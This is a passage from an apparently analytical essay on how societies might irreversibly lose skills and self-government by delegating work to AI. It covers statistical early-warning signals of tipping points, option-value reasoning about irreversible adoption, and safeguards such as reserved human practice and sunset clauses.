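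With n surveys, the standard error of a correlation c is roughly the square root of (1 − c²)/n. That gives 0.21 for the first period, 0.18 for the second, and about 0.27 for the difference between the two correlations. The difference is only 0.24, so the firm could not distinguish it from chance. It would need about 105 surveys in each period for the difference to be twice its standard error. The firm could not distinguish the doubling of the variance from chance either, because with twenty surveys in each period the variance would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5, even if the surveys were independent.

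More frequent surveys help only a little. With monthly surveys over the same forty years, the difference would still be 1.3 times its standard error. Even with continuous measurement, each period would have to last about 48 years. The length of the record matters more than the number of readings because there are few separate recoveries to observe in a slow process.

Slowing recovery is easier to detect in things that normally recover quickly. If the recovery rate fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a week, 48 weeks of continuous measurement in each period would be enough to detect the change. An insurer might therefore be able to tell whether its staff's rate of checking AI decisions is recovering more slowly after disruptions, provided that it normally recovers within a week or two.

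The insurer could also measure recovery directly. Scheffer and colleagues point out that small, deliberate disturbances can reveal the recovery rate without pushing a system over its threshold. For example, the insurer could suspend checks on small claims for a week in randomly chosen offices, then count the days until checking returned to normal. If it repeated this every year, it would not have to infer the recovery rate from fluctuations. Having many offices would also provide the repeated cases that Boettiger and Hastings recommend.

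### Tipping points that give no warning

In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) write that the usual method assumes the system approaches its tipping point slowly and under a consistent trend, the random shocks are small and simple, and the data are good enough to measure recovery. They add that researchers do not always state these assumptions and often have no clear way to check them.

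A large shock can tip a system that was not approaching its threshold, as the deeper staff cuts did to the close-reading profession. With *a* at 0.4, the profession's recovery rate stayed at 0.6 until the cuts, so even perfect measurements would have shown no change.

Large shocks may be common in politics. In *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) analysed countries' histories using V-Dem's data on democracy. Near what they call the critical regime, the sizes of political changes and the waiting times between them had heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme values outweigh many ordinary ones. If trust behaves similarly, we can infer little about the size of the next shock from twenty quiet years.

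Change can also be too fast for a system to follow. Suppose that reviewers must keep up with an AI system whose typical mistakes change from version to version. Let g be the gap between what they know about its mistakes and what they need to know, and let v be the speed at which the AI changes:

dg/dt = v − g(1 − g)

The term g(1 − g) is the speed at which reviewers catch up. It peaks at 0.25, when the gap g is 0.5. Reviewers catch up more slowly when the gap is small because they have little left to learn, and when it is large because they recognise too few mistakes to learn from.

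If v is 0.16, the gap settles at 0.2, however much the AI eventually changes. If v jumps to 0.30, the gap passes 1 after about nine units of time. From then on it would widen even if the AI stopped changing, because the reviewers' knowledge fades faster than they can renew it. By then the AI has changed by about 2.8. At the slower speed, the same change would have taken about 17 units and done no lasting damage.

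A gradual rise in v towards 0.25 would give a warning, because reviewers would recover more slowly from small setbacks. But if a new generation of models raised v from 0.16 to 0.30 at once, there would be no warning, because reviewers would have been recovering at the same rate until the jump.

Some permanent losses involve no tipping point. In the country with forty experts, the warning signs of growing fluctuations and slowing recovery don't appear before the last expert retires.

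Statistics can also warn of a tipping point that doesn't exist. In the mixed profession based on Biswas's model, an extra percentage point of unchecked use shrank by only 2% at each step, so the correlation between successive readings would be about 0.98. That would suggest an approaching tipping point, although the profession had none. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) conclude in their review, *Early warning signals*, that some systems shift abruptly without slowing down, and that slowing down is not always followed by an abrupt shift.

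### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly good test can give mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose a test detects 80% of the capacities that are in danger and raises a false alarm for 20% of those that are safe, and researchers apply it to 1,000 capacities, such as trust in the courts or doctors' ability to read scans, in many countries. If 1 in 20 is in danger, the test would correctly flag about 40 capacities and falsely flag about 190, so roughly four in five alarms would be false.

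| | In danger | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, are correct. Still, an alarm raises the estimated chance of danger from 5% to 17%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.3%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4%.

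A second, equally accurate test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. About 46% of the capacities flagged by both tests would then be in danger. But the correlation and variance calculated from one set of surveys are not independent tests, because the same unusual run of years can raise both.

The real figures for societal capacities are unknown. Du Plessis and colleagues mention simulations, records of the distant past and expert judgement as ways to estimate the share in danger, but they are writing about the climate. No comparable record exists of societies that relied heavily on AI, and the experts in the Delphi survey disagreed sharply about catastrophe.

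Even a correct warning would leave the date of the tipping point uncertain. Suppose researchers knew that a recovery rate had fallen from 1.0 to 0.5 in exactly twenty years. Du Plessis and colleagues explain that in the standard case, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line if conditions worsen steadily. The square has fallen from 1 to 0.25, so it would reach zero in about seven more years. In other cases, including the close-reading profession, the rate itself falls in a straight line and would reach zero in twenty more years. Researchers who did not know which case applied could not choose between the two dates.

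### Measuring a society while AI changes it

AI chatbots have been in wide use since late 2022, long enough for four or five yearly surveys. Researchers can use older data to see what was normal before AI, but they would still need decades of later surveys to detect a slower recovery in a measure such as national trust.

The technology also changes while researchers measure its effects. Suppose successive monthly readings are uncorrelated, but halfway through the record a new AI model shifts their average by two standard deviations. The correlation between successive readings over the whole record is then about 0.5, even though nobody's recovery has slowed. This happens because readings from the same half tend to lie on the same side of the overall average. Researchers can allow for a sudden shift if they know when it happened, but people adopt a new model over months, and developers often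 update one without changing its name.

Falling activity can produce another false signal. The random variance of any monthly percentage on Stack Overflow, such as the share of questions that receive an answer, is inversely proportional to the number of questions. The fall in questions alone made this variance about 77 times as large in July 2026 as in an average month of 2022.

AI-written material can hide the rise in variance that would warn of a tipping point. Suppose AI systems come to fill in 30% of the responses to an online survey, and their average answer never changes. The fluctuations in measured trust are then only 70% as large as those among people, so the measured variance is 49% of the true variance. If the rate at which trust recovers from shocks has halved in the meantime, the true variance has doubled, and the two effects almost exactly cancel. Trust would look stable in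 the survey while people moved closer to a tipping point.

AI answers could also cause a false alarm. If many came from the same model, an update could change them all in the same week. On social media, accounts that repost variations of one AI-written message for a month would make each day's posts resemble the previous day's. The vaccination study used tweets from years before AI-written text was common. A researcher who repeated it today would have to separate changes in people's attitudes from changes in what AI systems write.

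Processing can make even clean data misleading. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that smoothing data, filling gaps or merging records can change the variance and correlation used to calculate the warning. With social data, processing can include using an AI model to label posts as trusting or distrustful. If researchers replace the model partway through a study, the labels may change even though opinions have not. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different defensible versions of the data to see whether the result holds. Researchers could also interview a small random sample in person and compare those answers with the online ones.

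### Newer detection methods

Several newer methods use deep learning. Researchers simulate thousands of systems, some of which tip, and train a computer program on these examples to distinguish the systems that tip from those that don't. According to Du Plessis and colleagues, such programs can detect more true cases than variance and correlation do, with fewer false alarms and sometimes earlier.

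*Forecasting infectious disease outbreak risks from vaccine sentiments on social media* (He and Bauch, 2025) trained two programs on a simulated population in which opinions about vaccines and the spread of disease affect each other. The simulation included occasional very large shocks to make it more realistic. On simulated data, both programs consistently outperformed variance and correlation. The paper also applied the programs to real posts and found the results easier to interpret. University of Waterloo's *Predicting disease outbreaks using social media* describes a test on tens of thousands of posts from California just before the 2014 measles outbreak. But testing on a known outbreak doesn't measure how often the programs would raise false alarms.

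Newer methods have made some progress on fast change and random shocks. Hastings and colleagues report promising results from deep learning for systems that tip because conditions change too quickly. In-context learning lets a program adapt to a new kind of system from examples, without retraining. Du Plessis and colleagues write that programs trained only on slow approaches to a tipping point can use this method to predict tipping caused by fast change or random shocks with reasonable skill.

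A different technique for fast change is to calculate how far a system is from the moving boundary beyond which it cannot return. This requires a reliable model of the system and a forecast of the pressure on it. In the reviewer example, someone would have to know how people learn from AI's mistakes and how fast AI will change over its next few generations.

Other researchers try to get more out of limited data. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the variance, and *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026) addresses systems whose conditions shift during measurement. Better statistics may reduce the number of readings required, but they cannot supply decades of missing observations or recover people's opinions from answers that people did not write.

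Deep learning also depends heavily on its training examples. Du Plessis and colleagues report that deep-learning programs remain prone to false alarms on systems unlike those they were trained on. We don't have records of many societies that lost a capacity to AI, so the training examples have to come from models. Those examples would have to include many harmless cases that look dangerous, such as the mixed profession that recovers slowly but has no tipping point.

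## How to act before the threshold is known

A government that waits for proof of a tipping point may get it only after passing that point. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the similar problem of how to make an irreversible decision when better information will arrive later.

### What an open option is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave one of the first answers to the question of how to act before a threshold is known. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it next year, but they cannot undo logging. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, whenever they expect to learn more about what it is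 worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who plan for the average outcome as if it were certain make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The same reasoning applies to delegation. Suppose that a tax office can let an AI system decide all its cases, and that this gains 10 in each of two periods compared with human work. But there is a 0.3 probability that the system proves harmful. By then the staff can no longer take the work back, so the second period brings a loss of 40 instead of a gain of 10. The expected value of full delegation is

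10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = 5

The office could instead keep its staff in practice by giving them a fifth of the cases, which lowers the first-period gain to 8. If no harm appears, it delegates everything in the second period. If harm does appear, it returns to human work, which is worth 0. The expected value is now

8 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 15

Keeping the staff in practice means a certain loss of 2 but avoids a loss of 40 with probability p. It is the better choice when 40p is greater than 2, or when p is above 0.05.

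A planner who forgot that the office will learn more would choose full delegation until p reached 0.24, nearly five times the correct limit. At p = 0.1, full delegation is worth 15. Keeping the staff in practice is worth 17 if the office finds out whether the system is harmful before delegating, but it would be worth only 13 if the office had to delegate without knowing. The difference of 4 is the option value, which this planner would ignore.

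Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated an option value for a mountainous part of Mexico where botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits at $3.1 billion for developing the land and $0.8 billion for preserving it. The option value was still $328 million, so development made sense only if it also brought at least that much more in the present. Their proof covers all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

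### If harm shows only in use

Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning never depends on development, as botanists could study the wild corn without clearing the land. But some harms of AI may come to light only when many people use it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that fast adoption can then be best, because it reveals the harm sooner.

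The strength of this argument depends on whether people can reverse adoption. In Gans's model, harm can also occur in the first period. With the tax office's numbers and no discounting of the future, immediate full adoption is best up to a one-in-three chance of harm if adoption is reversible, but only up to one in nine if it is not. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is one in five, it is best to adopt at half the full scale and watch what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also favour gradual adoption when society learns about risks over time. They find that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

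People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both and proposes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a technology may grow in each period, which the regulator tightens or loosens as evidence arrives. The paper proves that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the policy later. But the paper leaves open where the limit should be, and its model has only one company, with no competitors that could overtake it.

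Trying AI in a few places is a simpler way to learn without committing everyone to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, supports limited pilots when what is learned will still be useful with the next generation of AI. The tax office could delegate fully to AI in three of its thirty regions and keep human staff in the rest. But lost skill does not show while the AI is working, so the pilot would have to last for years and include periods with the AI switched off.

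Lessons from a pause may also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a case in which only half of safety knowledge remains useful after each large step in AI capability. Pausing to learn is less attractive in that case, because much of the knowledge will no longer be useful by the time anyone needs it.

### When caution is irreversible too

Sunstein argues for paying a premium to avoid a harm that is both serious and irreversible, when regulators cannot yet tell how large or likely it is and expect to learn more. Irreversibility alone does not justify extra caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but does not call for a special policy. How much to pay depends on what would be lost by waiting. It also matters who would pay, since in some cases the poorest people would bear most of the cost.

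Precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own. Sunstein points out that a country that cuts coal use may build nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks, and cannot recover the money it spends on new equipment. If a hospital delays an AI system that catches cancers early, some patients will die who would have lived.

Sunstein also considers the argument that later generations will be richer and better informed, and so better able to deal with the problems they face. This argument is less convincing for a lost capacity than for many kinds of environmental damage, because losing the capacity may leave those generations knowing less. A richer country could offer teachers higher salaries and still find nobody qualified to hire.

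He also points out that people may value something for itself and not as a substitute for money. People who object to the extinction of tigers are usually concerned about more than the expense of replacing them. Many people value self-government in the same way, and would count its loss as a harm even if AI governed well. The tax office's calculation doesn't count this harm separately. Someone could raise the loss above 40 to include it, but economics provides no way to determine by how much.

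In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays in developing AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and such AI might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use. But he deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now. A permanent loss of self-government would fall largely on people not yet born, so his calculation leaves out much of that harm.

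Rivals who do not wait may take customers from a cautious company, which raises its cost of waiting. They may also destroy what everyone would need for a recovery, for example by hiring away the last teachers. The table shows how such changes affect the value of keeping the tax office's staff practised at their work.

| Assumption | Value if the chance of harm is 10% | Value if the chance of harm is 30% |
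|---|---|---|
| The original example | 17 | 15 |
| Keeping people in practice also costs lives, valued at 5 | 12 | 10 |
| The office has only a one-in-four chance of noticing the harm in time | 14 | 8 |
| There is a three-in-four chance that rivals make a return impossible anyway | 14 | 6 |
| There is a one-in-three chance that caution hardens into a lasting ban on AI | 14 | 12.7 |
| For comparison: full delegation | 15 | 5 |

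At a 10% chance of harm, any one of these changes makes full delegation the better choice. At 30%, no single change is enough, though two together can be. The value of keeping people in practice falls to 1 if doing so leads to deaths and rivals are also likely to make a return impossible. People who agree about option value can still disagree about AI because they estimate these numbers differently.

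A company has less reason to be careful than society does. With the same figures and a 30% chance of harm, a firm does better by delegating everything if it would bear less than a sixth of the loss. Voluntary restraint is therefore unlikely to last, but a rule that binds all competitors at least keeps careful firms from losing business. Countries have no common authority to impose such a rule, but a country that keeps its experts could later teach the others.

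### Safeguards and what they protect

The main safeguards address different obstacles to recovery.

| Safeguard | Obstacle it addresses | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved practice | Nobody can still do the work | Simulations; pilots' lasting manual skill | AI's benefits on the reserved tasks |
| Minimum human participation | Nobody has the power to order a return | Mostly argument | Salaries and slower decisions |
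| Preserved records and training routes | Nothing remains to rebuild from, or relearning is slow | A few historical cases | Low for records, higher for training posts |
| Sunset clauses | Nobody gets round to reconsidering | Mixed experience in other fields | Repeated reviews; uncertainty for suppliers |
| Caps and pauses | The loss happens faster than people can learn or adjust | Mathematical models | Benefits forgone by everyone |

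The tax office may have to reserve more cases for practice than in the example, because a 20% rule did not prevent a large loss of skill in simulations by Park and colleagues. If it had to reserve 40% of its cases, its first-period gain would fall to 6, which would still be worthwhile at any chance of harm above 10%. Practice alone may not be enough. The Polish endoscopists may have become worse at unaided examinations even though they did nearly as many of them as before.

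A rule requiring a minimum level of human participation in decisions keeps people in a position to order a return to human control. Moon and Boudreaux suggest setting the minimum separately for each field, according to what legitimacy and reversibility require. They add that standards bodies could treat the make-up of decision-making groups as a measurable AI risk, alongside reliability and security. But a human vote does little good if the voter approves whatever the AI recommends, so the rule depends on also reserving some work for people to practise on, so that they stay competent.

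Records are a cheap way to preserve knowledge, but engineers working on Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, found that records can omit the crucial step. Training that keeps teachers and students in contact is more reliable but more expensive. According to MIT's summary of the knowledge-collapse model, AI erodes shared knowledge in professions with mandatory training but doesn't eliminate it.

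The number of training places matters as much as their existence. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose their jobs to AI and queue for limited retraining. In the model, shortening the transition by 70% raises the share who leave the labour force for good from 8% to 26%, even though AI eventually takes over the same amount of work. A profession relearning a skill would face a similar queue. If a country could retrain 200 doctors a year to read scans without AI, retraining 2,000 would take ten years.

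A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a fixed date unless someone renews it, which makes going back the default. Sunstein cites an opinion by the American judge Stephen Breyer, who thought that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once it is built. Sunstein also notes that it can be worth giving up flexibility in advance to guard against short-sightedness and pressure from interest groups. But renewal can become a habit. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, but it renewed the best-known one repeatedly, and it lapsed for good only in 2020. An expiry date is also of little use if staff cannot take over when the arrangement ends, so a recovery drill should take place well before then.

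Caps and pauses protect every capacity at once, but they also require giving up the most. One example is the two-step policy from the knowledge-collapse model, a halt followed by a permanent cap. For jobs, Levy Yeyati estimates that the faster transition produces a net gain in welfare if AI's remaining gain in labour productivity at full adoption is at least 7.2%, and a net gain in market output if it is at least 12%. A productivity gain of 10% would therefore justify the faster transition on welfare but not on market output.

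A pause can also backfire. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, development could move to less careful countries or into military programmes, an early pause could make people unwilling to accept a later one, or a temporary halt could become permanent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. A delay would give institutions time to prepare, but people could keep losing skills by relying on the AI they already have.

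Nobody knows the probability of harm, so cheap safeguards are the easiest to justify. If good records and a yearly drill cost the tax office 0.5 and preserved its ability to return, they would be worthwhile at any chance of harm above 1.25%. A pause that cost 10 would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 25%.

### Questions for judging a loss

People can assess a particular loss without knowing where its tipping point is. They can ask what would rebuild the lost capacity, who could order the rebuilding, how long it would take, and whether those answers are getting worse.

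Take a parole board that stops interviewing prisoners and relies on an AI system's assessment of each one.

| Question | In the first year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| What would rebuild the board's judgement? | Its own members, who remember how to interview | Retired members, and old cases with known outcomes |
| Who could order it? | The board's chair | Parliament, because the law now requires the AI assessment |
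| How long would it take? | A few weeks | Two years of recruitment and training |

The board's decisions might look equally good throughout those ten years, even though every answer has become worse. In the first year, the chair could stop the decline by having members interview one prisoner in five. After ten years, that would require a new law and people to teach the interviewers.
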